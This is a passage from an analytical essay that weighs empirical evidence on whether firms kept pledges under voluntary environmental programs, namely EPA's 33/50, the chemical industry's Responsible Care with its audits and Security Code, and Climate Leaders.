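However, companies had other reasons to cut the 17 chemicals. Governments had agreed under the Montreal Protocol to phase out two of them, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, because they damage the ozone layer. Congress had also listed the program's chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies could expect limits on them later. Even non-members cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 36 percent between 1990 and 1995.

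### The dispute over the program's effect

Several studies have tried to separate the program's effect from these other influences, and their results conflict. Khanna and Damon found that membership reduced chemical companies' releases, and Innes and Sam found a much larger effect across manufacturing. Vidovic and Khanna found no effect in a 2007 article or in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011). Shanti Gamper-Rabindran's 2006 results varied by industry.

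Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, a conference draft, found that plants that joined cut their releases faster than others. They reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2012). (Madhu Khanna worked with Damon and with Bi, and Neha Khanna with Vidovic.)

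| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies, up to 1993 | A cut of less than 19% |
| Gamper-Rabindran | Plants in eight industries, without the two ozone-depleting chemicals | Cuts in two industries, increases in two, no clear effect in four |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Companies in several industries, 1991–95 | None |
| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturing companies, 1989–95 | A cut of over 45% of members' 1990 releases |
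| Bi and Khanna | 12,463 plants, 860 of which joined, 1991–95 | Faster cuts at plants that joined |
| Vidovic and Khanna | 2,034 plants, all owned by member companies, 1991–95 | None |

Studies disagree partly over how to handle earlier trends. According to Bi and Khanna, the 2007 article by Vidovic and Khanna showed that the effect Khanna and Damon found disappears in a broader set of industries after adjusting for cuts made before the program and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Innes and Sam also adjusted for yearly changes but still found a large effect, perhaps partly because of their sample. Non-members in that sample had made larger proportional cuts than members before 1991, so an earlier trend would have made an effect harder to find, whereas among all eligible companies it would have made one easier to find.

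Innes and Sam's estimate is hard to believe as a figure for the whole program. Members cut their releases by 55 percent between 1990 and 1995. If the program accounted for 45 points of that, members would have cut only about 10 percent without it. They had cut twice that in the two years before the program, and non-members cut 36 percent in the same five years. Innes and Sam also found that 70 to 85 percent of the effect came in 1992, the first full year after most members joined. Companies may have made easy cuts quickly, but some of the cuts probably came from projects that were under way before they signed.

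Self-selection is harder to deal with. Innes and Sam estimated each company's likelihood of joining and used it to correct for unmeasured differences between members and non-members. The correction was statistically significant, which suggests that members would have cut releases more than others even without the program. Bi and Khanna relied partly on when EPA sent its invitations. Companies invited in 1991 had more opportunity to join than those invited later, so the timing could help isolate the effect of joining if it was otherwise unrelated to releases. But EPA's 1991 invitations went to companies that had reported releases of the chemicals in 1988, while many later invitations went to companies that began reporting afterwards, so the two groups' releases may have followed different trends regardless of the program.

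Another disagreement is about what counts as a member. EPA counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. In Bi and Khanna's data, member companies owned 5,852 plants, but only 1,033 of those plants joined individually. In the draft, the annual rate of reduction was 35 percent higher at plants that joined, but only about 6 percent higher when Bi and Khanna counted every plant of a member company. About 18 percent of the members' plants joined, and 18 percent of 35 is roughly 6, so companies may have made extra cuts only at the plants they signed up.

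Joining may have led those plants to cut more, or companies may have signed up plants they already planned to clean up, and either could explain that pattern. Bi and Khanna found large extra cuts at plants that joined in 1991 but no clear extra cuts at those that joined later. The early joiners may have been more committed, or they may have already planned more cuts.

Vidovic and Khanna looked only at plants owned by member companies, and compared those that had made their own commitment with those that had not. They chose this comparison because the publicity went to the company as a whole, so a plant had little to gain from making its own commitment. The plants that made one did not cut emissions more than the others, which is hard to reconcile with Bi and Khanna's result. The comparison is a good test of whether a plant's own commitment mattered, but a weak test of the program as a whole,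 because it would miss any cuts that joining led a company to make at all of its plants.

The treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals seems to explain less of the program's measured effect than critics feared. In Bi and Khanna's data, these chemicals made up 17 percent of releases at plants that joined and 10 percent at other plants, so the treaty would have reduced members' totals more even without the program. Gamper-Rabindran excluded them for this reason and found that the program reduced releases in the paper and fabricated metal industries but increased them in the chemical and primary metal industries. Bi and Khanna found effects of about the same size when they analyzed the two ozone-depleting chemicals and the other 15 separately. If the treaty had produced their result, the effect on the other 15 should have been much smaller.

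EPA's totals leave out chemicals that a plant sends for recycling, so a plant could lower its reported releases by shipping more to a recycler without using less solvent. Recycling the solvent may still be better for the environment than releasing it, but it isn't the pollution prevention that EPA wanted to encourage.

The program probably led some plants to cut releases more than they otherwise would have, especially those that joined early. The size of the effect is very uncertain and seems to have varied by industry. The results do not support crediting the program with most of the decline in releases.

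### What members did after 1995

EPA's certificates and progress reports ended with the program in 1995. Members that had cut releases only for the recognition could then have let them rise again. Hoang and colleagues followed about 20,000 plants through 2013 to see whether they did. Their conference draft compares changes at members' plants with changes at other plants, weights releases by toxicity, and controls for membership in Responsible Care. They estimate that membership reduced releases by as much as 66 percent during the program and by a further 20 to 30 percent between 1996 and 2013.

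Lasting cuts would make sense if members had replaced equipment or redesigned processes. A plant that has switched to water-based paint has little reason to switch back, because it has already paid most of the cost and can maintain the change at little expense. The threat of regulation also remained, because companies still expected limits on hazardous air pollutants.

But Hoang and colleagues also found large effects on chemicals that the program never covered. Members cut those by as much as 27 percent during the program and up to 60 percent afterwards. Hoang and colleagues interpret this as a spillover, in which companies applied what they learned about preventing one kind of pollution to others. Self-selection could also explain it, since companies that were becoming cleaner in general would have cut the other chemicals with or without the program. The raw totals for the first year after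 the program provide little support for a lasting difference between members and non-members. From 1995 to 1996, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 10 percent among members and 11 percent among non-members.

Sam and colleagues looked for how the program might have reduced emissions by studying 107 large companies that had answered a 1994 survey about total quality environmental management. Under this system, managers treat pollution as a defect in production and look for its causes. Program members were more likely to have adopted the system, and adopters released less pollution. In 1997 and 1998, after the program had ended, the system seemed to reduce releases more at members than at other companies.

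If that is right, the program may have lowered abatement costs by helping companies find cheap emission cuts they had overlooked. But the survey does not record when each company adopted the system, so some may have done so before they joined. Sam and colleagues found that having the system did not predict joining, which makes the reverse explanation less likely. Something else, such as the arrival of a new environmental director, could still have led a company both to adopt the system and to join.

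Evidence on innovation is mixed. Hoang and colleagues found that members adopted more techniques for preventing pollution at its source than non-members, although the difference faded over time. They also cite a 2013 study by Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam, which found that membership reduced patenting after 1995. Members may have concentrated on installing existing techniques.

### Cost and the pledges that companies kept

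The studies of who joined 33/50 and whether it reduced emissions don't examine whether the companies that kept their pledges had made pledges that cost less to keep. EPA's totals allow a rough comparison between the 593 companies that met a calculable pledge and the 186 that didn't.

| | Pledge met | Pledge missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged cut, as a share of 1988 releases | 47% | 52% |
| Share of the pledged cut already made by 1990 | 47% | 28% |
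| Cut still needed, as a share of 1990 releases | 32% | 44% |
| Actual change in releases, 1990–95 | −65% | +1% |

Companies that missed their pledges had promised slightly larger cuts and had made less progress on them before the program began. As a group, they still needed to cut 44 percent of their 1990 releases, compared with 32 percent for the companies that succeeded. Since deeper cuts usually cost more, this fits the common interpretation.

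It is weak support, though. The figures are totals, so a few large companies could account for much of the difference. A company whose production grew could also have missed its pledge despite working hard to reduce its releases. And 44 percent of one company's releases may be cheaper to eliminate than 32 percent of another's. There is almost no direct evidence on costs. Mazurek, who reviewed American voluntary programs for the National Academies, thought it virtually impossible to tell whether the programs affected abatement costs.

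Khanna and Damon came closest to measuring what the program cost companies. They found that membership lowered chemical companies' current return on investment but raised investors' expectations of their long-run profits. Membership therefore seems to have cost companies some money at first, which investors expected them to recover. In the keeping condition, such a promise would have a moderate c and a g or M large enough to justify it.

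For most members, the extra cost was probably modest. The average calculable pledge was to cut releases by 48 percent from 1988 levels by about 1995, and non-members cut theirs by 40 percent over the same period. The companies that met their pledges cut 492 million pounds, though they had promised only 316 million. If the pledge had been the main reason for their cuts, more of them would probably have stopped near the goal.

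The program can't show whether firms keep expensive promises, because companies chose their own goals, could count cuts made before the program, and were under pressure to reduce the same chemicals for other reasons. We might learn more about the role of cost from the 186 companies that missed their pledges, but EPA's final report gives only their releases, not what meeting the pledges would have cost them.

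## Responsible Care: pollution, accidents and outside audits

EPA ran 33/50, but the chemical industry wrote and policed Responsible Care itself. The American program had no mandatory outside audits for more than a decade. The trade association then introduced them, which let researchers study whether audits changed what members did.

### How the program worked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public was already losing confidence in chemical companies. King and Lenox report that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

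In the early 1980s Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometers of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, whereas people farther away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. A single company could do little to change that reputation. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the program to this problem. It began as a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. Several members hesitated to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. After the Bhopal disaster the association made signing a condition of membership, and its American counterpart adopted a similar program at the end of the decade.

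In the United States, too, a company that refused the code lost its membership, and with it the association's lobbying and technical help. This gave companies a stronger reason to sign the code than to carry it out. Each year a company rated its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* describes a six-point scale, on which 1 meant no action, 4 meant the company was carrying out its plans, and 6 meant it had its practices in place and was reassessing them. Because the codes set no pollution levels, a firm could give itself a 6 without having cut its emissions.

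The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the program's first decade. This may have been because every member complied or because the association didn't want to lose members. Antitrust law also made punishment difficult, since it often restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association relied mainly on embarrassment, for instance by letting chief executives see at closed meetings which companies were behind.

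The Canadian association was slightly tougher, asking one company to leave for not carrying out the public outreach that the code required. Moffet and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether any company left because of the cost, but at most one had by 1998. Small companies often stayed out of the association, partly because of the cost, so this is better evidence about the firms that joined than about the industry as a whole.

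### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using Toxics Release Inventory data for 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals that require an emergency report after a smaller spill. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, making a given type of product, would normally emit. Even a small plant got a bad score if it emitted more than this.

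By this measure, the firms that joined were dirtier than their peers. They were also larger, more specialized in chemicals, and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which company names and brands they recognized. Well-known firms had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Dirty firms may have had more to learn from other members or wanted the label to hide their poor performance.

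After Responsible Care began, members' scores improved more slowly than those of other companies. The gap was small compared with the usual year-to-year swings, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record at other times. But that stricter comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

King and Lenox also looked at total emissions, starting three years before the program. In their company-level estimates, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members after 1990 and by about 2 for members. In their plant-level estimates, members' rate rose by more than 2 points, but still by less than non-members' did. The difference remained clear when they compared each company or plant with its own record.

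This is fairly strong evidence that members didn't pull ahead, though it doesn't prove that joining slowed them down. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned activists' attention to nonmembers. If so, comparing the two groups would hide part of the program's benefit. Members may also have reported releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved, partly because emissions often drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment.

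### A second attempt to deal with self-selection

If firms that found it hard to cut pollution joined Responsible Care for the good publicity, a simple comparison of members and non-members would make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

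The method, instrumental variables, relies on something that pushes a firm to join but doesn't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose a company owns one plant in New Jersey and another in Louisiana. Local officials force the New Jersey plant to clean up. Joining Responsible Care now costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, so it joins. The Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for a reason unrelated to its own pollution. If many plants like the Louisiana one end up cleaner than similar plants whose owners got no such push, the program probably caused the difference.

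The method fails if the New Jersey cleanup affects Louisiana in some other way, such as through engineers applying what they learned at both plants. It also can't work for a company with only one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used two other factors that push companies to join, which were whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its part of the industry. These are less convincing, because companies that joined a lobbying group years earlier may differ from the rest in ways that affect pollution.

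Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the program. It also raised pollution intensity, meaning pollution relative to the plant's size, by an estimated 15.1 percent. For comparison, pollution across all plants in the study's sample fell by about 4 percent a year.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, could not distinguish the program's effect on air pollution intensity from zero. Membership was associated with about 20 percent more pollution, but correcting for self-selection reduced the difference to 3 to 5 percent, so most of the apparent harm came from the kind of firm that joined.

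| Study | Plants | Members compared with similar non-members |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606, 1987–96 | Slower improvement after 1990, unclear in some estimates |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, earlier version | 2,735, 1988–2001 | Between 2% less and 12% more pollution intensity |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013 | 3,278, 1988–2001 | 15.9% more pollution |

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no advantage for members when they compared plants with similar past pollution. In the raw figures from the earlier version, members' average pollution intensity fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, and non-members' by only 2.6 percent. But members started out dirtier and probably had more cheap cuts left, and a few very dirty plants can dominate an average.

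Joining could plausibly make a plant dirtier. A company with a respected label may face less pressure from activists and inspectors, as members of 33/50 apparently did, and may then spend less on pollution control. The earlier version offers some support for this. Plants that had been relatively clean did worse under the program than dirty ones, perhaps because they could rely on the label. Still, the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

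### Accidents

The codes also covered plant safety, where the results look quite different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three, about one a year for every 78 plants.

Accidents were more common at members' plants than elsewhere, but members' plants may have been more dangerous to begin with. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore looked again for a factor that made firms more likely to join but did not itself affect accidents. They used the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's toxic releases. Federal law required plants to control these pollutants, so firms with a high share had to buy control equipment anyway, and joining cost them little extra. They argue that this equipment, such as an incinerator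 for fumes, has little effect on whether a tank explodes.

| Accidents per 100 plants per year | All | Process-related | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed at non-members' plants | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Observed at members' plants | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Estimated at members' plants with the program | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Estimated at members' plants without it | 4.31 | 6.70 | 1.10 |
| Estimated effect of the program | −2.99 | −5.75 | −0.60 |

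Process-related accidents include leaks, fires, explosions and other accidents in which investigators found violations related to the codes. On these estimates, the program cut total accidents at members' plants by 69 percent and process-related accidents by 86 percent. The estimated effect on fatal accidents is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

These estimated effects are too large to take literally. The first two are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than most researchers use. The estimates also imply that, without the program, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants.

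Worse, the model predicts 6.70 process-related accidents without the program but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. Process-related accidents are a subset of all accidents, so at least one of these estimates must be far off.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program and estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. If the program caused that reduction, it prevented a little under 30 percent of the accidents members would otherwise have had. This figure is more believable, although matching can't account for dangers that don't show up in the data. The program probably made plants safer, but by much less than the headline estimate suggests.

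### Why members might improve safety and neglect pollution

An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while toxic fumes mostly drift over other people. So a natural explanation is that firms act to prevent harm to themselves but neglect harm to others. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that preventing accidents reduces liability and insurance costs, and that managers can do much of it by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution, they argue, often requires new equipment and may bring the firm no profit, especially when no law limits the chemical.

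Their figures give a rough idea of the private gain. They estimate that an accident causes $26 million in property damage on average, and that the losses avoided across 1,037 plants total $180 million to $800 million a year, or about $170,000 to $770,000 per plant. In the keeping condition, g is large for safety and c may be fairly small.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain the result, though. Companies outside the program had the same reason to prevent explosions, which would ruin them too. The program must have added something, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think it was attention, because chief executives had to sign safety reports and answer to their peers, and plants had to audit themselves. If they are right, the program worked mainly by helping firms do something that was already profitable. That would make safety an inexpensive commitment as well as a self-serving one, and the comparison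 can't show whether low cost or self-interest mattered more.

The benefits don't divide neatly between a company and everyone else, either. Bhopal's victims were mostly neighbors, and a bad accident anywhere damages every chemical company's reputation. Companies could also gain from reducing pollution. Von Knebel quotes a report that some insurance brokers cut environmental liability premiums by up to 30 percent for firms that had made progress on the codes.

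Visibility may matter more than who gets hurt. When an accident kills someone, regulators investigate and newspapers report it. A small daily release appears in a public database, but few people will notice if it is slightly larger than last year's. Safety therefore has a higher q·r in the keeping condition, as well as a higher g. The industry also created the program in response to accidents, so leading companies had a strong reason to press others on safety.

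Regulation could also explain why accidents fell more at members' plants. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule on managing dangerous chemical processes. If members' plants had more of these processes, the rule would have reduced their accidents by more, even without Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran control for past inspections and penalties at each plant, but these may not capture how much work the new rule required.

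Differences in method may also explain part of the contrast. The pollution and accident studies cover similar plants and years, but they use different external factors to correct for self-selection, and both sets of results are sensitive to how researchers made that correction. A better test would compare accidents that damaged only the plant with accidents that mostly harmed its neighbors. If self-interest is the main explanation, the program should have reduced the first kind more.

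### Outside audits

In 1996 the American association introduced a voluntary review in which companies checked one another's management systems. About 60 percent of members took part, but the association didn't routinely publish the results. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member.

One reason was that the law had come to require much of what the program did. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, preliminary draft) reports that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the program's activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. By 2002, members could therefore keep most of their promises just by obeying the law, so the program no longer did much to set them apart. Some companies had begun to distance themselves from it.

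Certification officially began in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years. Auditors visited headquarters and a sample of plants. According to von Knebel, a company with more than 40 sites had to have at least eight of them audited, and a company that failed to get certified could lose its membership.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the published version of the draft, compares the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants. It covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no statistically discernible effect on average. In the draft, emissions were falling at both groups of plants, and the rate of decline at members' plants did not change relative to the others.

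Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms, also from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the program reduced accidents, since the program may have improved safety in the 1990s and audits may have added nothing to that.

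These results count against the idea that audits make members keep their promises, but the audits were fairly weak. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing progress. They did not require it to meet any limit on emissions, so a plant could pass without polluting less. Companies also chose their own auditors, who would have wanted to be hired again.

Timing could hide a modest effect. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have improved before 2005, while others may not have improved until their first audit in 2006 or 2007. Serious accidents are also rare, so only a fairly large change would show up clearly. The studies make a dramatic improvement unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

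Evidence on a similar type of audit is more favorable. The association modeled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. In their review of earlier research, Vidovic and colleagues consider two studies the most systematic, one by Potoski and Prakash and one by Toffel. Both found that plants certified under ISO 14001 cut pollution more than other plants. Another study found no association between certification and lower emissions.

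Plants choose whether to seek ISO certification, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on all its members at once. Toffel, like Potoski and Prakash, tried to correct for self-selection, but some bias may remain. That bias is an obvious possible explanation if the same kind of audit seems to work only when firms choose it.

### Sanctions

Audits can reveal that a firm has broken its commitment, but someone still has to act on the findings. King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to improve safety. The institute inspects its members' plants, and by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had twice shown its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's federal regulator. In one case the commission carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignored the institute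 therefore risked a federal shutdown as well as embarrassment.

King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They infer that industry programs may need sanctions from well-informed outsiders. The comparison is consistent with that idea but can't establish it, because the two industries differ in other ways. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so each firm had less to gain from cutting corners and less opportunity to free ride.

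Sanctions may also affect who joins. A dirty company has less reason to join just to protect its reputation if it expects to be exposed and expelled. Responsible Care had no such threat in the 1990s, and it attracted dirtier firms. But those firms also had the most to learn from the program, so they may have joined for that reason, without meaning to cheat.

The Canadian program's record is more hopeful. It made members publish their emissions from 1993 and introduced outside verification in 1994. Between 1992 and 1999 members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent while producing more. Moffet and colleagues credit the program with getting every member to make cuts, instead of just a few leaders. They also note that government reporting rules, another voluntary program and legal limits on some chemicals contributed. These causes cannot be separated without comparable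 figures for companies outside the program.

### The association's own figures

The association's current statistics have the same problem. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists the following changes among members since 2017.

| Measure | Change since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Energy intensity | −5% |
| Greenhouse gas intensity | −14% |
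| Nitrogen oxide intensity | −15% |
| Sulfur oxide intensity | −39% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | −6% |

Four of the five figures are intensities, amounts relative to a measure of activity such as production, so they can fall while pollution rises. If a company increased its output by 30 percent and cut its greenhouse gas intensity by 14 percent, it would emit about 12 percent more greenhouse gas. Only the figure for hazardous air pollutants appears to be a change in the total, and it amounts to roughly 1 percent a year.

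Figures like these can show whether members are getting cleaner and are on course for a goal, but not whether Responsible Care is the reason. Coal has become less common as a fuel across American industry, which would lower sulfur emissions with or without a code. The average also improves if a dirty company leaves the program, even when no plant becomes cleaner. For hazardous air pollutants, researchers could use the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members with companies outside the program.

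### The Security Code

The Security Code, which the association added after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is the best candidate for an expensive promise that members kept. Members had to sort their plants into four risk tiers, assess each plant's vulnerability, and make improvements in proportion to the danger. Outsiders such as police officers, firefighters or insurance auditors then had to check the work.

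Von Knebel quotes the association as saying that members "have invested more than $17 billion" under the code. The figure comes from an association representative's testimony to a Senate committee in June 2018, when Congress was deciding whether to renew federal security rules for chemical plants. The association had an interest in showing legislators how much its members had done.

Taken at face value, $17 billion over 16 years is a little more than $1 billion a year, or an average of about $8 million a year for each of the roughly 130 member companies. That is a serious expense for a medium-sized manufacturer, although a large one could easily afford it. It is also much more than anyone has shown that firms spent because of 33/50.

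But members would probably have spent some of this without the code. After September 2001, any sensible owner of a large chemical plant would have bought better fences and cameras and hired more guards, which also protect against theft and sabotage. The federal government also recognized the code as an anti-terrorism measure, which limited members' legal liability if someone attacked a plant. So g was probably large, and nobody knows how much of the $17 billion members spent because of the code.

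Federal rules also required some of this spending for about 11 of the 16 years that the figure covers. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, introduced in 2007, required high-risk plants to assess their vulnerabilities and adopt security measures. After that, members with such plants would have had to do much of the work even if the association had dropped its code.

The rules also took much from the Security Code, including its vulnerability assessments and risk tiers. If members aimed to prevent regulation, they failed, but they may have ended up with rules they could meet cheaply because they had already done much of the work. Companies outside the association would have had more to do. A firm that expected this would have had a reason to spend money early, even on an unenforceable promise.

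The code therefore fits the prediction that firms keep expensive promises when doing so benefits them or a law is likely, but it provides little evidence that they will make large sacrifices to benefit others. Congress let the federal rules lapse in July 2023, which made much of the code voluntary again for the plants those rules had covered. Members' security spending since then would be a better test than the $17 billion.

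## Government records of goals set, met and dropped: Climate Leaders and similar programs

The studies of Responsible Care compare averages across hundreds of plants, which can hide whether a particular firm kept its promise. GAO and EPA's Inspector General reviewed the files of several voluntary programs and recorded which members had set a goal, what the goal was and, in some cases, whether the member met it. Most of these audits lack comparison groups, so they are weak evidence on whether a reduction would have happened without the program, but they are better evidence on what firms were willing to promise.

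### Climate Leaders: from joining to setting a goal

A company could join Climate Leaders without naming a goal, but it agreed to work toward setting one, which EPA expected to take about two years. The company first inventoried its emissions for a base year, from which EPA would measure progress. EPA checked the company's plan for collecting the data against a list of 30 items and visited at least one site, though the company could hire an outside verifier instead. EPA offered each company up to 80 hours of technical help with the inventory and the plan.

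GAO counted how far the 74 members had got by November 2005.

| Step | Members that had completed it |
|---|---|
| Submitted a base-year inventory | 61 |
| Submitted a draft data plan | 60 |
| Set a goal | 38 |
| Received a site visit from EPA | 25 |
| Obtained EPA's final approval of the inventory | 11 |

Members could take the steps in any order, so at least 27 of the 38 goals used a starting point that EPA hadn't yet approved. This probably mattered little, because an EPA official said first inventories usually captured about 95 percent of a company's emissions.

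Some of the 36 members without a goal had only just joined, but 13 of the 35 companies that joined in 2002, the program's first year, still had no goal almost three years later. Nine of the 13 were negotiating with EPA, and four hadn't started. Five of the 16 companies that joined in 2003 also had no goal.

Most of the reasons EPA gave GAO for these companies' delays were administrative. EPA didn't finish its own reporting guidelines until April 2004, and some companies had never counted their emissions before. Reorganizations and staff turnover caused further delays. Cost does seem to have mattered in two cases, where the companies had reason to wait until they knew how expensive a goal would be. One was in a lawsuit that would probably affect its future emissions, and it didn't want to set a goal until the case ended. The other faced a regulation that could make an aggressive goal harder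 to meet.

EPA had no written policy for companies that fell behind. It could phone them, write to them or remove them, and by November 2005 it had removed none. GAO recommended a written policy, and according to GAO's follow-up, EPA posted one in February 2010. The policy gave large companies 24 months to finish their base-year reports and propose a goal, and EPA would automatically remove any that missed the deadline. If EPA had applied this rule from the start, the 13 companies from 2002 that had fallen behind would have had to propose a goal or leave by the end of 2004.

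### Absolute and per-unit goals

Of the 38 companies with goals, 19 promised to cut their total emissions (an absolute goal). Another 18 promised to cut emissions per unit of output, such as a ton of cement or a dollar of revenue, and IBM promised both.

As with Responsible Care's intensity figures, emissions per unit can fall while the total rises. Miller Brewing promised to cut its emissions per barrel by 18 percent between 2001 and 2006. Imagine a brewer with the same goal that makes a million barrels a year and emits 100,000 tons. Its total emissions change by

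(1 + growth in output) × (1 − cut per barrel) − 1

If the brewer meets its goal exactly and makes 30 percent more beer, its emissions rise by 6.6 percent. They rise whenever output grows by more than about 22 percent. The table compares this goal with a promise to cut total emissions by 10 percent.

| Change in output | Emissions allowed by the 18% per-barrel goal (tons) | Emissions allowed by the 10% absolute goal (tons) |
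|---|---|---|
| −20% | 65,600 | 90,000 |
| None | 82,000 | 90,000 |
| +10% | 90,200 | 90,000 |
| +30% | 106,600 | 90,000 |

The absolute goal is stricter for a brewer that grows quickly, and the per-barrel goal is stricter for one that doesn't. If output falls by 20 percent, emissions drop to 80,000 tons and the brewer meets the absolute goal without doing anything else to cut them. Eastman Kodak, for example, promised to cut its total emissions by 10 percent between 2002 and 2008, while digital cameras were destroying its film business.

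Goals for emissions per dollar are looser still, unless the company adjusts them for inflation. A company that raises its prices by 20 percent and changes nothing else cuts its emissions per dollar of revenue by 17 percent. Four of the 19 companies with per-unit goals measured them in financial terms, including Pfizer, which aimed for a 35 percent cut per dollar of revenue between 2000 and 2007.

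The same arithmetic applied to the national goal that Climate Leaders was meant to serve. In 2002 President George W. Bush set a target of cutting emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 percent in ten years. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, expected that measure to fall 14 percent without any new policy. By 2006 it expected a 17 percent fall, largely because energy prices had risen, even as total emissions rose 14 percent.

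EPA tried to keep companies from exploiting these weaknesses. It expected each proposed goal to be markedly better than the improvement it projected for the company's industry. It also checked that companies weren't cutting emissions merely by shrinking or outsourcing. Five companies expected to reach their goals in 2005, and EPA projected that four of them would also cut their total emissions, although only one had an absolute goal. A per-unit goal therefore allows total emissions to rise, but they don't necessarily do so.

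### Goals met, and the end of the program

EPA told GAO that five members had met their goals by April 2006. Five members had goals due in 2005: Baxter, General Motors, IBM, SC Johnson and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a federal research center. These are probably the same five, in which case every member whose deadline had passed had met its goal.

That is a better record than 33/50's, but it comes from only five members, all of which measured their progress from 2000, two years before the program opened. A company that agreed in 2003 to a goal for 2000 to 2005 already knew how more than half of the period had gone. Of the 38 goals, 22 had a base year of 2000 or 2001. EPA asked for the most recent data available, to stop companies from counting old reductions, and the gap between the base year and the program's launch was shorter than in 33/50, but members could still promise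 reductions they had partly made.

The other 33 goals had deadlines between 2006 and 2012, and some of the companies that set them merged or were bought before their deadlines. Cinergy, a power company with a goal for 2010, merged with Duke Energy in 2006. Sun Microsystems had a goal for 2012, but Oracle bought it in 2010. A promise can lapse this way without anyone deciding to break it, because the buyer may never have agreed to it.

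EPA announced on September 15, 2010, only seven months after posting the policy on removing laggards, that it would wind down Climate Leaders over the following year. FMLink's *EPA to transition Climate Leaders to state or private sector programs* (2010) reports that technical help and goal-setting were among the services to end. EPA cited its new reporting rule and the outside programs, and said it could use its resources better by helping companies learn from the mandatory data. None of these reasons concerns whether members were meeting their goals. Futran's *Lessons Learned from EPA's Climate Leaders Program* (2011) says that EPA often cancels voluntary programs, for reasons ranging from poor execution to a change in political priorities.

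Four of the 38 goals were due in 2012, after the program had closed, so the companies that set them could no longer earn EPA's recognition by meeting them. This lowered q·r in the keeping condition but left the cost of the remaining cuts unchanged. The threat of a law had also receded, because the Senate gave up on a national climate bill in the summer of 2010. Four companies, one of which was Sun, are too few to test whether these changes affected whether companies met their goals.

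### How investors reacted

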